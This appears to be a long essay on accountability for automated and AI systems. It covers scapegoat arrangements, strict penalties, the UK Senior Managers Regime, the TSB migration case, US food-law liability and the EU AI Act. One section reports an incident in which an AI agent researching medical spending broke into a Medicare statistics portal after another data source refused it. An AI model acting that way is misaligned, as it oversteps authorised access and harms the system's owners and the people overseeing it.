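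Maximilian Kiener asked in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) whether a person could close a responsibility gap just by declaring that she takes responsibility, as a patient can make an operation permissible by consenting to it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejected this proposal but argued that people can make themselves answerable before or after the harm.

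It seems right to separate blame from the duties to explain and apologise. Whether the commander deserves blame depends on what he did and knew, and no announcement can change that. But he can agree to take on the duties to explain and apologise, as people often do with other duties.

One worry about Kiener's proposal is that someone who knows nothing about the credit system could declare herself answerable for it. She would then owe the customers an explanation that she could not give.

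### A person paid to resign

In Daniel Pennac's novel *Au bonheur des ogres* (1985), a Paris department store employs Benjamin Malaussène as a scapegoat. When a customer complains, a manager berates Malaussène until he weeps, and the customer drops the complaint out of pity.

Suppose the lender hires Mr Grey for similar work and puts his name on every automated system. He attends no meetings and reads no reports. His salary is £100,000. If a system harms more than 10,000 customers, he apologises on television, resigns and collects £400,000, and the lender hires a replacement on the same terms.

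This arrangement provides more of what accountability requires than one might expect. The public knows whose name to look up. Someone apologises, perhaps sincerely, and someone visibly loses a job. Grey accepted the post in advance, knowing fully what it involved, so he has taken responsibility about as explicitly as anyone can. Pettit, whom Da Silva quotes on this point, distinguishes the person who deserves blame from the one who "carries the can", which is Grey's job.

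He cannot give an account. If a regulator asks why the lender let one feed change 12,000 limits, he has nothing to say, so the regulator cannot catch him in a false answer. The regulator can judge him only on his resignation. Once he has left, the lender can answer further questions by saying that the person responsible has gone.

The arrangement also makes the next failure more likely, because the lender can treat a resignation as an operating expense. If weekend monitoring costs £800,000 a year and the lender has one large failure a year, it saves £300,000 by employing Grey instead of paying for the monitoring. That figure leaves out the customers' losses.

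We can repair the arrangement in two ways. One is to cancel the £400,000, so that Grey is really ruined when he resigns. The regulator still learns no more than before, and the lender has added an injustice to a resignation that already served no purpose. The other is to keep the payment but give Grey full access to the staff and logs, and require him to answer questions for six months before he leaves. His loss is still fake, but the customers find out what happened, and the regulator can use his answers to decide what the lender must change. Most customers would have good reason to prefer the second repair, even though the desire to see someone suffer is strong after a failure, because the forum gains very little from suffering alone.

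### Whether punishment without fault is fair

An organisation might accept all this and still want its named person to face a real penalty whenever the system does harm. The argument that such a penalty is unfair runs as follows:

1. To punish someone is to impose a burden that condemns her for what happened.
2. It is fair to condemn her only if she deserves it.
3. She deserves it only if she was at fault, which requires enough control and knowledge.
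4. A named person can do everything her post requires, and the system can still do harm.
5. So it is unfair to punish her for that harm.

The first premise limits the argument to penalties that condemn, so the argument does not cover a lost bonus. The third restates the usual conditions for blame. The fourth is hard to deny, because the funeral rule could pass checks that any competent lender would have trusted.

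The usual reply to the second premise is that a burden can be fair because someone agreed to bear it, and the head of lending accepted a well-paid post knowing what came with it. Insurers pay for fires they did not start, and nobody thinks they are wronged. Suppose that under her contract she loses £60,000 after any large failure, and that there is a 10% chance of one each year. The clause costs her £6,000 a year on average. If the lender pays her £10,000 extra to accept it, and she understood the risk and could have taken another job, she has little to complain about when she loses the money.

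This reply works for money but not for condemnation. If she had signed a contract agreeing that the regulator could find her negligent after any failure, the finding would still be false whenever she had been careful. Her signature makes it fair to take her £60,000 but cannot make her negligent. The same goes for a criminal conviction, and no salary seems to be the right price for one. (Some courts have accepted convictions of managers with little proof of personal fault, as the United States Supreme Court did in the Park case of 1975.)

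Agreement also requires that she knew what she was accepting. A head of lending who signs before seeing the vendor's contract cannot judge whether the chance of a large failure is 10% or 60%. At 60%, the clause costs her £36,000 a year on average, and the extra £10,000 no longer covers it.

Supporters of strict penalties also argue that if a forum has to prove fault, careless managers will often escape, because it is difficult to prove what a manager knew. Strict penalties catch them and may encourage everyone else to take more care. But a penalty can only encourage care in someone whose care makes a difference. A head of lending with no control over the feed cannot make it safer, so a strict penalty instead gives her a reason to refuse the post or demand more money for it.

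A forum can also deal with the problem of proof without punishing careful people. It can presume that the manager was at fault and let her show that she took reasonable care, as British food law does with shopkeepers who sell unsafe food. This rule is demanding for a manager who kept no evidence, so it gives managers a reason to keep some.

### The Medicare hearing

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from another agency, failed, and turned to the portal, where it obtained public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found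 no evidence of access to patient records.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and the incident does not come up | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
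| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI | 109 |

Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of Guardian Australia's reporting, mentions the meeting on 1 September. It does not make clear whether Altman knew about the incident at the time.

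Altman declined to attend the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon began with an apology, though he was answering largely for the actions of others, including a machine that had not been instructed to break into anything.

He was able to explain a good deal. He said OpenAI had waited after discovering the incident because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He now thought this was wrong, and that it is better to notify people even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. That admission was useful because it showed the committee how much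 the country had depended on OpenAI choosing to disclose the breach.

Members also wanted to know why the company had not gone directly to ministers. The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws, which the agency checked once a day. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says he thinks people at the company saw a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He says OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

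Kwon's reason for the delay covers only the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email, not the 54 days before that, when the company apparently did not know what its agent had done. The explanations that Information Age and KBC quote are about what "we" wanted and what "people" were thinking, and do not identify anyone who decided to wait. A committee given only such explanations can judge the company's conduct, but cannot tell whether a junior engineer followed a bad procedure or a senior executive overruled a good one.

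A member of parliament asked Kwon one small question he could not answer with certainty, which was whether staff had used AI to write the email. He replied that he did not think so but would check. A few days later, according to Antena 3, Guardian Australia reported, citing an unnamed source, that AI had produced some of the wording and formatting and that people had reviewed the final version before sending it. If the report is right, Kwon's guess was wrong, but his reply was still proper. Nobody can know every detail of what an organisation did, and a witness who promises to check is more useful than one who bluffs, provided that he does check and reports back.

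Kwon could not have answered for the whole delay either. After the email arrived, nine more days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it, and officials in Canberra would have to explain those days.

The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". On 10 November the government said it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

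None of this applied to OpenAI yet. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they could decide whether to notify anyone, and the government planned to introduce its legislation in 2027. The recommendation on reporting was only that the government "consider" a mandatory scheme, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The prime minister did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a weaker source because it is a repost, adds that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

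Kwon's appearance was therefore nearly the opposite of Mr Grey's resignation. Kwon explained much of what had happened and faced questions about it, and the consequences announced in November applied to companies' future conduct. But he had to apologise in public for a failure that had angered a country, which is to some extent a consequence on Bovens's broad view. His appearance was probably more useful to the Australians than his resignation would have been, because they learned why the notice was late and could design a reporting rule around it.

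### What an account needs on record

Answering questions like the committee's requires reconstructing what happened, which is expensive if nobody planned for it. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents. Information Age reports that the search covers around 50 petabytes and uses about 7,000 processors. Such a search can show what agents did, but it is less likely to show why a person approved a test or what she checked first.

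Software development is a good place to look for records of the second kind, because programmers already log almost everything. Farrag and Saber studied 121 documents about four tools that write code on their own: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Eighteen were policies from seven providers. They divided the work into nine steps, from assigning a task to putting the finished code into use. At each step they asked who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

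The steps leave many records of actions, so a team can usually find out who submitted a change and who merged it into the main program. But none of the nine steps leaves a record of the user's own checking, whichever of the four tools is used. GitHub's log shows that someone submitted a review, but its listed fields include neither the reviewer's verdict nor what the reviewer examined. The log keeps the entry for 180 days, so the entry for a January approval will have expired by September.

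Compulsory checks do not fill this gap. Of the 18 checking mechanisms in the study, 15 block work until the check is done, but teams can switch off, leave off or sometimes bypass 13 of those. One requires a person to click a button before automated tests run on an agent's code, which the person can do without reading the code. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, yet the company also offers a product that approves low-risk changes by itself. A manager could therefore be answerable for an approval that no person gave.

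The study relies on what vendors publish, and a vendor could have a suitable record that its public pages do not mention. It is also hard to prove that something is missing from a large set of documents. Later readers refuted five of the first coder's eight specific claims that a feature was undocumented, though the general finding about checks held up on rereading. Long before machines wrote the code, an approval was weak evidence that a reviewer had searched for faults. Farrag and Saber cite an older analysis of 570 review comments at Microsoft, in which only 14% concerned defects.

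At the lender, a useful record would have to state what the approver tested, what she found, and why she went ahead. Suppose the new head of lending opens the file on Monday and reads:

*12 March. Tested the feed with missing values and with incomes ten times too low. The model accepted both. Approved on condition that the data team blocks such values first. J. Patel.*

With this entry she can tell the regulator that the lender knew about the weakness in March, and that someone was supposed to guard against it. She also knows to ask the data team whether the block was ever built. If the file had said only "Approved, J. Patel", she would know who to blame but not what had gone wrong. The entry also protects Patel, who can use it to show that she looked for the fault and set a sensible condition.

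Detailed entries take time to write, and people who expect an inquiry may write them mainly to protect themselves. Software can also produce a convincing paragraph about tests that nobody ran. The regulator should therefore talk to Patel as well as read her note, and ask her which values she tried and what she would have done if the data team had refused.

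## Laws that name a responsible person

A regulator can question Patel because the file shows what her job was. After the 2008 financial crisis, British authorities often had no such file for the people who ran the failed banks. In 2012, after banks were found to have manipulated the LIBOR interest rate, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the Commission complained that top bankers escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making".

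Those excuses are hard to disprove if nobody has written down who was supposed to know what. The bank HBOS needed a rescue in 2008, but by 2013 the authorities had fined only one of its executives, the head of corporate lending. The Commission thought the bank's chairman and chief executives bore responsibility too.

If a signed document puts a manager in charge of lending in advance, she can't easily claim later that lending was not her concern or that it belonged to a committee. But being named doesn't give her more knowledge or power, so a law that names people also needs a standard for judging them.

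### How the Senior Managers Regime works

Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to British banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks and insurers.

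A firm divides its business into areas and proposes a senior manager for each important one. Its application to the regulator must include a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out what the manager will be accountable for. Once the regulator approves her, she must take reasonable steps to keep her area within the rules. Reasonable steps are those that someone in her post could reasonably be expected to take.

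If something goes wrong, the regulators can take action against her on two grounds, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. She may have failed in her "duty of responsibility", which is to take the steps expected of her to prevent a breach in her area or stop it from continuing. Or she may have broken the regulators' conduct rules, which require her to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business is effectively controlled and complies with regulation.

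To use the duty of responsibility against the head of lending, a regulator would have to prove four things:

1. She was a senior manager at the time.
2. The lender broke a regulatory requirement.
3. She was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

The second point means that harm alone is not enough for the duty to apply. If 12,000 customers lost credit but the lender broke no rule, it does not apply. The fourth point protects a manager who did her job well but was unlucky.

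The Commission had wanted the manager to have to prove that the steps they took were adequate, much as a British shopkeeper who sells unsafe food must prove that she took care. Parliament wrote this into the original Act in 2013 but reversed it in 2016, after banks and their lawyers objected. A regulator must now prove that the manager's steps fell short.

Proving that a manager acted unreasonably can be difficult, as the case of John Pottage shows. He became head of the Swiss bank UBS's British wealth management business in 2006 and found weaknesses in its controls. The regulator at the time fined him £100,000 for not ordering a full review soon enough. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2012. It accepted that the controls were flawed but found that the regulator had not proved his more gradual response unreasonable. The case predates the current regime, but the standard was similar, so the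 decision would help a head of lending who inherits a faulty system and starts to repair it in a sensible order.

A bill to remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from statute had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The law firm expected the bill to become law by the end of the year, but was unsure how political changes at Downing Street would affect it.

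### TSB's weekend

The most instructive case so far involves the chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, and its supplier, SABIS. TSB ran on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a British version of its own platform. SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, would build and run the new platform with the help of 85 other companies.

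TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for designing and managing the move and for the relationship with SABIS. He had previously been chief executive of its Spanish arm. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what he knew and did. The first two columns of the table summarise its account, and the third restates its criticisms as questions he could have asked.

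| Date | What happened | What he could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | A report he helped to write finds faults in services that have already moved, and slow recovery from them | Can SABIS still deliver the rest? |
| October 2017 | TSB's board hears that the bank cannot yet see all the risks from SABIS's subcontractors | How does SABIS test and monitor them? |
| 5 April 2018 | SABIS writes that it is confident, though some tests are unfinished | Which tests remain, and when will we see the results? |
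| 10 April | The last of four critical subcontractors confirms that it is ready | What conditions did the four attach, and did SABIS challenge them? |
| 17 April | The remaining tests finish, and Abarca signs a statement that SABIS is prepared | Will SABIS now confirm in writing that the work is complete? |
| 18 April | The board considers a 972-page memorandum recommending the move | |

The letter of 5 April was partly a prediction. SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable" that the outstanding tests would reveal no cause for concern. All but one of the subcontractors' confirmations listed tasks or tests still to be done. Abarca knew that work remained, but he did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had critically assessed what its subcontractors told it.

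The board did not see the letter in which SABIS predicted it would be ready. It relied on one paragraph in which Abarca wrote that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready and that he was satisfied the confirmation was reliable.

TSB switched to the new platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The customer data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Returning to the old platform was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

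The PRA found in 2023 that Abarca had broken a conduct rule by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. It set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his £777,357 income for the year. He received a 30% discount for settling early, so he paid £81,620, about 38 days' pay. According to the Bank of England, TSB had already paid the two regulators £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

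### What the fine was for

Abarca could not have avoided responsibility by pointing out that SABIS built the platform, because the PRA holds that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities, even to a company in the same group. But the PRA did not require him to guarantee that the platform would work. The breach it found ended on 22 April, the day the platform went live, and consisted entirely of his failure to do things he should have done before then. The same reasoning would have cleared him if he had obtained the test results, challenged the subcontractors' conditions and put the evidence before the board, and the platform had still failed because of a fault that no reasonable check would have revealed.

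He also had most of the abilities a person needs to be blamed fairly. He had six months' warning from the early faults, and he could order further checks. He had played a key part in postponing the move once, in September 2017, so he could presumably have argued for another delay. The PRA did not find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly, or broken the rules on purpose.

The outcome mattered in two other ways, though. The PRA opened its investigation because of the disruption, and it set the fine at 15% partly because of the number of customers affected and the eight months it took to put things right. A chief information officer who relied on the same letter but had no disruption would have broken the same rule, but probably nobody would have found out. This is the difference between Wolf's two careless drivers. A regulator with limited staff can defensibly start with the failures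 that hurt people, but this teaches managers that carelessness is punished only when it leads to a scandal.

The PRA also concluded that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption. That finding doesn't establish that better questions would have prevented the disruption, but a review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May (2019) makes it plausible. The review found that SABIS had tested performance in only one of the platform's two data centres. Someone who asked for a list of completed tests might well have noticed this.

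The law firm Macfarlanes points out that the PRA's findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board, and wonders whether regulators might one day hold senior managers liable for their subordinates' failings. The regime's wording suggests that regulators would still have to show what the manager personally failed to do. At the lender, they could not fine the head of lending merely because a data engineer altered the feed, but they could ask what she had done to make sure that someone checked such changes.

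### Five levels of autonomy

TSB's platform moved money when customers told it to. A system that makes its own decisions raises a further difficulty, which the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine as part of a review of AI in consumer finance. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and divided AI systems into five levels by what the human still does. The examples in the table apply these levels to the lender.

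| Level | Human role | Example | How well the regime works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who uses AI as a tool | The analyst asks for a summary of a customer's file | Effectively |
| 2 | Collaborator, who works alongside it | She and the system work through the file together | Effectively |
| 3 | Consultant, who decides on its recommendations | The system recommends a cut and she decides | Effectively, though she may need to challenge it |
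| 4 | Approver, who authorises what it has prepared | The system prepares the cut and waits for her approval | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| 5 | Observer, who monitors while it acts within limits | The system cuts limits by itself | Meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate |

Mills thinks the regime needs no replacement, and reports that no firm argued for a different model of accountability. He expects strain at the fourth and fifth levels because the systems may be too opaque for a manager to show why they did something, and their performance may drift after she has tested them. Parts of a decision may also take place in another company's model, which can change without her agreement. The regulator may then have a name on file but be unable to identify anyone who was responsible in practice. Mills cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's work on responsibility gaps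 for this point.

He says that at the fifth level accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". This makes sense if one separates having to answer for a system from being to blame for what it does. When a system cuts limits by itself, the regulator still knows whom to summon, but it becomes unclear whether that person could have done anything differently, which the regulator has to prove.

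The boundary between the third and fourth levels looks less firm. An analyst with 72 seconds per case does much the same thing whether her screen shows "recommended" or "ready to approve", so a lender could formally be at the third level and have little human control. The head of lending may have more control over a fifth-level system that stops after 500 cuts. The levels describe the person closest to each decision, and a senior manager's control depends more on the limits she can set.

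Mills suggests that the strain may ease because future models may be easier to explain, and because better tools for testing and monitoring could help managers show that they took reasonable steps. He also argues that personal accountability becomes more valuable if firms race to adopt AI. A firm can treat a fine as a cost of growth, but a manager is less likely to see it that way if she may be fined herself.

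For now, most of the industry seems to be at the lower levels. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. The firms chose to respond, so the figure may not hold for the whole sector.

### How clear "reasonable steps" is

Managers and their lawyers were already asking for guidance before the Mills Review. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported calls in January for the regulator to close gaps that could leave managers exposed when AI fails. The industry body TheCityUK asked how the regime applies when a product depends on a long chain of suppliers, some of them unregulated. Some of its members wanted worked examples, while others wanted any clarification to start from clearly defined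 problems. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps.

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks of AI in their areas, and seek information and expertise where they need it. Some firms had deployed AI tools before arranging oversight, which left gaps in who was accountable, and staff had no clear way to raise risks when they emerged. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) draws the practical lesson that a firm should be able to say who oversees a model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it.

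That would have helped the lender, where the analyst watched the flagged cases but nobody watched the feed. But the advice to take "reasonable steps" to understand a risk repeats the phrase that managers wanted explained. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies and notes that the FCA calls its examples illustrative and says they create no new requirements. David Rundle, a partner at a law firm, objected in a comment piece, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

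The FCA has some reason to avoid a fixed list, which would soon be out of date and which managers might complete without thinking further. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to update its examples as the technology changes. However, a manager who takes up a post this year has to decide now how much testing is enough, and a regulator may judge her decision in 2031.

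Until courts or regulators have decided cases about AI, the TSB notice is probably the better guide, because it shows what a regulator found inadequate. If a vendor writes that it is confident its model can handle faulty data, the head of lending should ask which faults the vendor has tested and how the model responded. If the model misbehaves in a small trial, she should reassess the vendor before a full launch. When she recommends the launch to her board, she should present the evidence as well as her conclusion.

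### Park and the defence of powerlessness

Under American food and drug law, a manager's liability depends less on what the manager knew. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to him about it in January 1972. When they returned in March, conditions had improved, but there were still signs of rodents. The government prosecuted Park and the company. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial.

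He said he had consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the manager in Baltimore was dealing with the problem. He said he could not think of anything more constructive he could have done. He conceded that he was responsible for the whole operation and that inspectors had found similar problems at a Philadelphia warehouse two years earlier. The jury convicted him and the judge fined him $250.

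The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). An earlier case had allowed convictions of people who stood in a "responsible relation" to a danger to the public. Under *Park*, prosecutors must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They do not have to show that he knew about the violation. A senior title is not enough by itself, because the title must have carried authority over the problem.

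The defendant can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power. The Court said the law demands a very high standard of foresight and vigilance but not what is "objectively impossible". Three of the nine justices dissented because they thought the jury should have had to find Park at least negligent.

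The test keeps the control condition for blame and drops most of the knowledge condition. Under a similar law, a head of lending could defend herself by showing that she had no authority over the feed, but not by showing that nobody had told her about it. It is doubtful whether convicting people on this basis is fair, since a conviction condemns them. Park's own case is less troubling than the rule, because the warnings he received gave him good reason, as Abarca had, to distrust the people who assured him that the problem was being dealt with.

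The fine was trivial, but the offence can carry a prison sentence. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg producer whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

### The European Union's competent overseer

The EU's AI Act describes what a responsible person must be able to do in more detail than either of these laws, but does not make that person answer to a regulator. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider, such as the lender's vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output,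 and stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it fails in these duties, the organisation itself can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

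The two articles come close to requiring someone who can observe and stop a system. They cover influence over the system less fully, since the overseer may have no say in its design or in the decision to buy it. A lender could satisfy much of Article 26 by training the analyst and giving her a stop button, without mentioning the head of lending. This protects the analyst from legal punishment, though her employer can still dismiss her.

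These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Nobody can therefore say yet how regulators will treat an overseer who has the right training but handles 400 cases a day.

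### A name for the information

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for a much narrower task. Once the Act is fully in force, a company must answer for how each self-driving vehicle drives. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but can lose that immunity by, for example, ignoring a proper request to take over. A law like this makes it much harder to assume that the person at the wheel is to blame, as people did after the crash in Tempe.

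The company must also nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it gives the authorities. If the company withholds safety information, or supplies safety information that is false or misleading, the nominated individual can be guilty of an offence too. She has a defence if she took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent this.

She has to make sure that what the company tells the regulator is true and complete, which one person with access to the engineers and the test records can realistically do. She does not have to guarantee that the vehicle never hits anyone. The equivalent for the lender would be to name someone responsible for the accuracy of its safety tests and incident reports, while the company remained liable for wrongful cuts. There is little evidence yet of how well the Act works, as the government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement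 it fully in the second half of 2027.

| Law | Who is accountable | What must be shown | What clears the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | A manager named in advance for an area | She did not take reasonable steps | Nothing further, as the regulator must prove its case |
| Park | Whichever officer had authority over the violation | He could have prevented or corrected it and did not | Evidence of powerlessness that prosecutors cannot rebut |
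| EU AI Act | The firm, which must assign capable overseers | The firm failed in its duties | The Act's fines do not target the overseer |
| Automated Vehicles Act | The company, and an individual nominated for its information | The company gave false safety information or withheld it | Reasonable precautions and all due diligence |

### Whether naming changes behaviour

Most of the evidence on the Senior Managers Regime comes from what firms and managers say about it. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. When the FCA reviewed the banks' experience in 2019, it also heard that senior managers were taking their responsibilities more seriously, but many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

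A bank has a reason to be positive when it answers a survey from its own regulator. Managers may also believe they have become more careful when they have mainly become more anxious. Neither exercise compared failure rates at firms under the regime with those at similar firms outside it, so neither can show that customers suffered less harm. Such a comparison would be difficult because every large British bank came under the regime on the same day, and large failures are rare.

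The threat of punishment under the regime has also been fairly distant. Macfarlanes reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and in 2023 the firm expected more fines within two years. An investigation is unpleasant even if it ends without a penalty, but a fine like Abarca's, equal to 38 days' pay, may not frighten managers much. If the regime works, it is probably mainly because managers start asking questions about an area once they have signed to take responsibility for it.

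After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, American lawmakers passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies then relied less on accounting adjustments to improve their reported profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions are harder for an auditor to challenge and can cost the company more. The Act changed many things at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of personal certification.

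Surgery provides better evidence of what happens when the public can link a result to a named person. In 2013 England began publishing individual surgeons' death rates for bowel cancer operations. Vallance and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2018) compared planned operations before and after the change. Deaths within 90 days fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, somewhat faster than the existing trend, and the study found no sign that surgeons had started to avoid high-risk patients. It had no comparison group without publication, so other improvements in care may explain part of the fall.

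Even this success comes from a case where the named person has more control than the head of lending does. A surgeon sees the patient, performs the operation and can change her technique next week, while a manager who cannot see the vendor's model has far fewer ways to improve her results.

### Defensive conduct

Publishing surgeons' results has also gone badly. New York and Pennsylvania started reporting death rates for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared patients in these states with similar patients elsewhere. Surgeons and hospitals shifted bypass operations toward healthier patients, and outcomes worsened for the sickest. The published figures were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see risks that the adjustment missed.

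Doctors have described the same behaviour themselves. Narins and colleagues (2005) surveyed New York cardiologists who perform angioplasty, a procedure to open blocked arteries, and 79% said that the publication of death rates influenced whether they treated particular patients. Self-report is more convincing here than in the PRA's survey because the doctors were admitting something that reflected badly on them.

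A named manager has more ways to protect herself than a surgeon does. She can negotiate a narrower Statement of Responsibilities, so that a troublesome system falls between her area and someone else's. She can collect letters of comfort from suppliers, as Abarca did, although his case shows that a letter doesn't protect a manager who had reason to doubt it. She can commission long reports and not read them. Some defensive work is useful to everyone, such as Patel's note about the tests she ran. A forum can encourage this kind of work by asking what the manager learned from a document instead of whether she has one.

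What the regulator counts matters as much. If the regulator judges the head of lending only by the number of credit limits wrongly cut, she has a good reason to stop lending to people with irregular incomes. The system is more likely to misjudge them, and refusing them credit doesn't add to the count.

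## Holding the organisation accountable instead

A regulator could hold the lender accountable instead, which would give the manager fewer reasons to protect herself. The lender bought the model, profits from the system and has the money to compensate customers. It will probably still exist after the head of lending has moved to another job. Some philosophers go further and think an organisation can deserve blame even when none of its members does.

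### When a company can be to blame

Individualists reject this idea. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, they believe that facts about individual people can in principle explain everything a group does. On their view, "the lender cut the limits" is only shorthand for what various employees did.

Peter French made an influential case that a company can itself be morally responsible in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). A company has a chart of who may decide what, and rules for when a decision counts as the company's own. If the lender's committee approves a threshold under those rules, the lender has acted, and its reasons may differ from those of any committee member. An engineer who alters the data feed to win a bet is acting only for himself or herself, because the rules don't make that decision the lender's.

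This shows how a company can have intentions, but not that it can respond to moral reasons. Philip Pettit added that in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). He proposed three conditions for any agent, human or not, to be fit to be held responsible:

1. It faces a choice between options that are better or worse, or right or wrong.
2. It can understand the options and get the evidence it needs to judge them.
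3. It has the control it needs to act on its judgment.

An organisation that meets these conditions is a group agent. Pettit thinks the organisation's judgments are its own because a group that reasons consistently must sometimes accept a conclusion that most of its members reject, as the release committee did.

The lender faced a choice of this kind when it let one feed change limits without anyone confirming the cuts. It meets the second condition if its committee had the staff and information to compare that arrangement with a safer one, even if the committee never did so. It is less clear that the lender meets the third condition. If the committee had asked for a check on the feed and the data team had ignored it, the lender would resemble the man with agoraphobia, who knows he should help but cannot go outside. Pettit would still see a reason to hold such a lender responsible, because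 doing so may push it to develop the control it lacks, which is also why parents treat teenagers as responsible.

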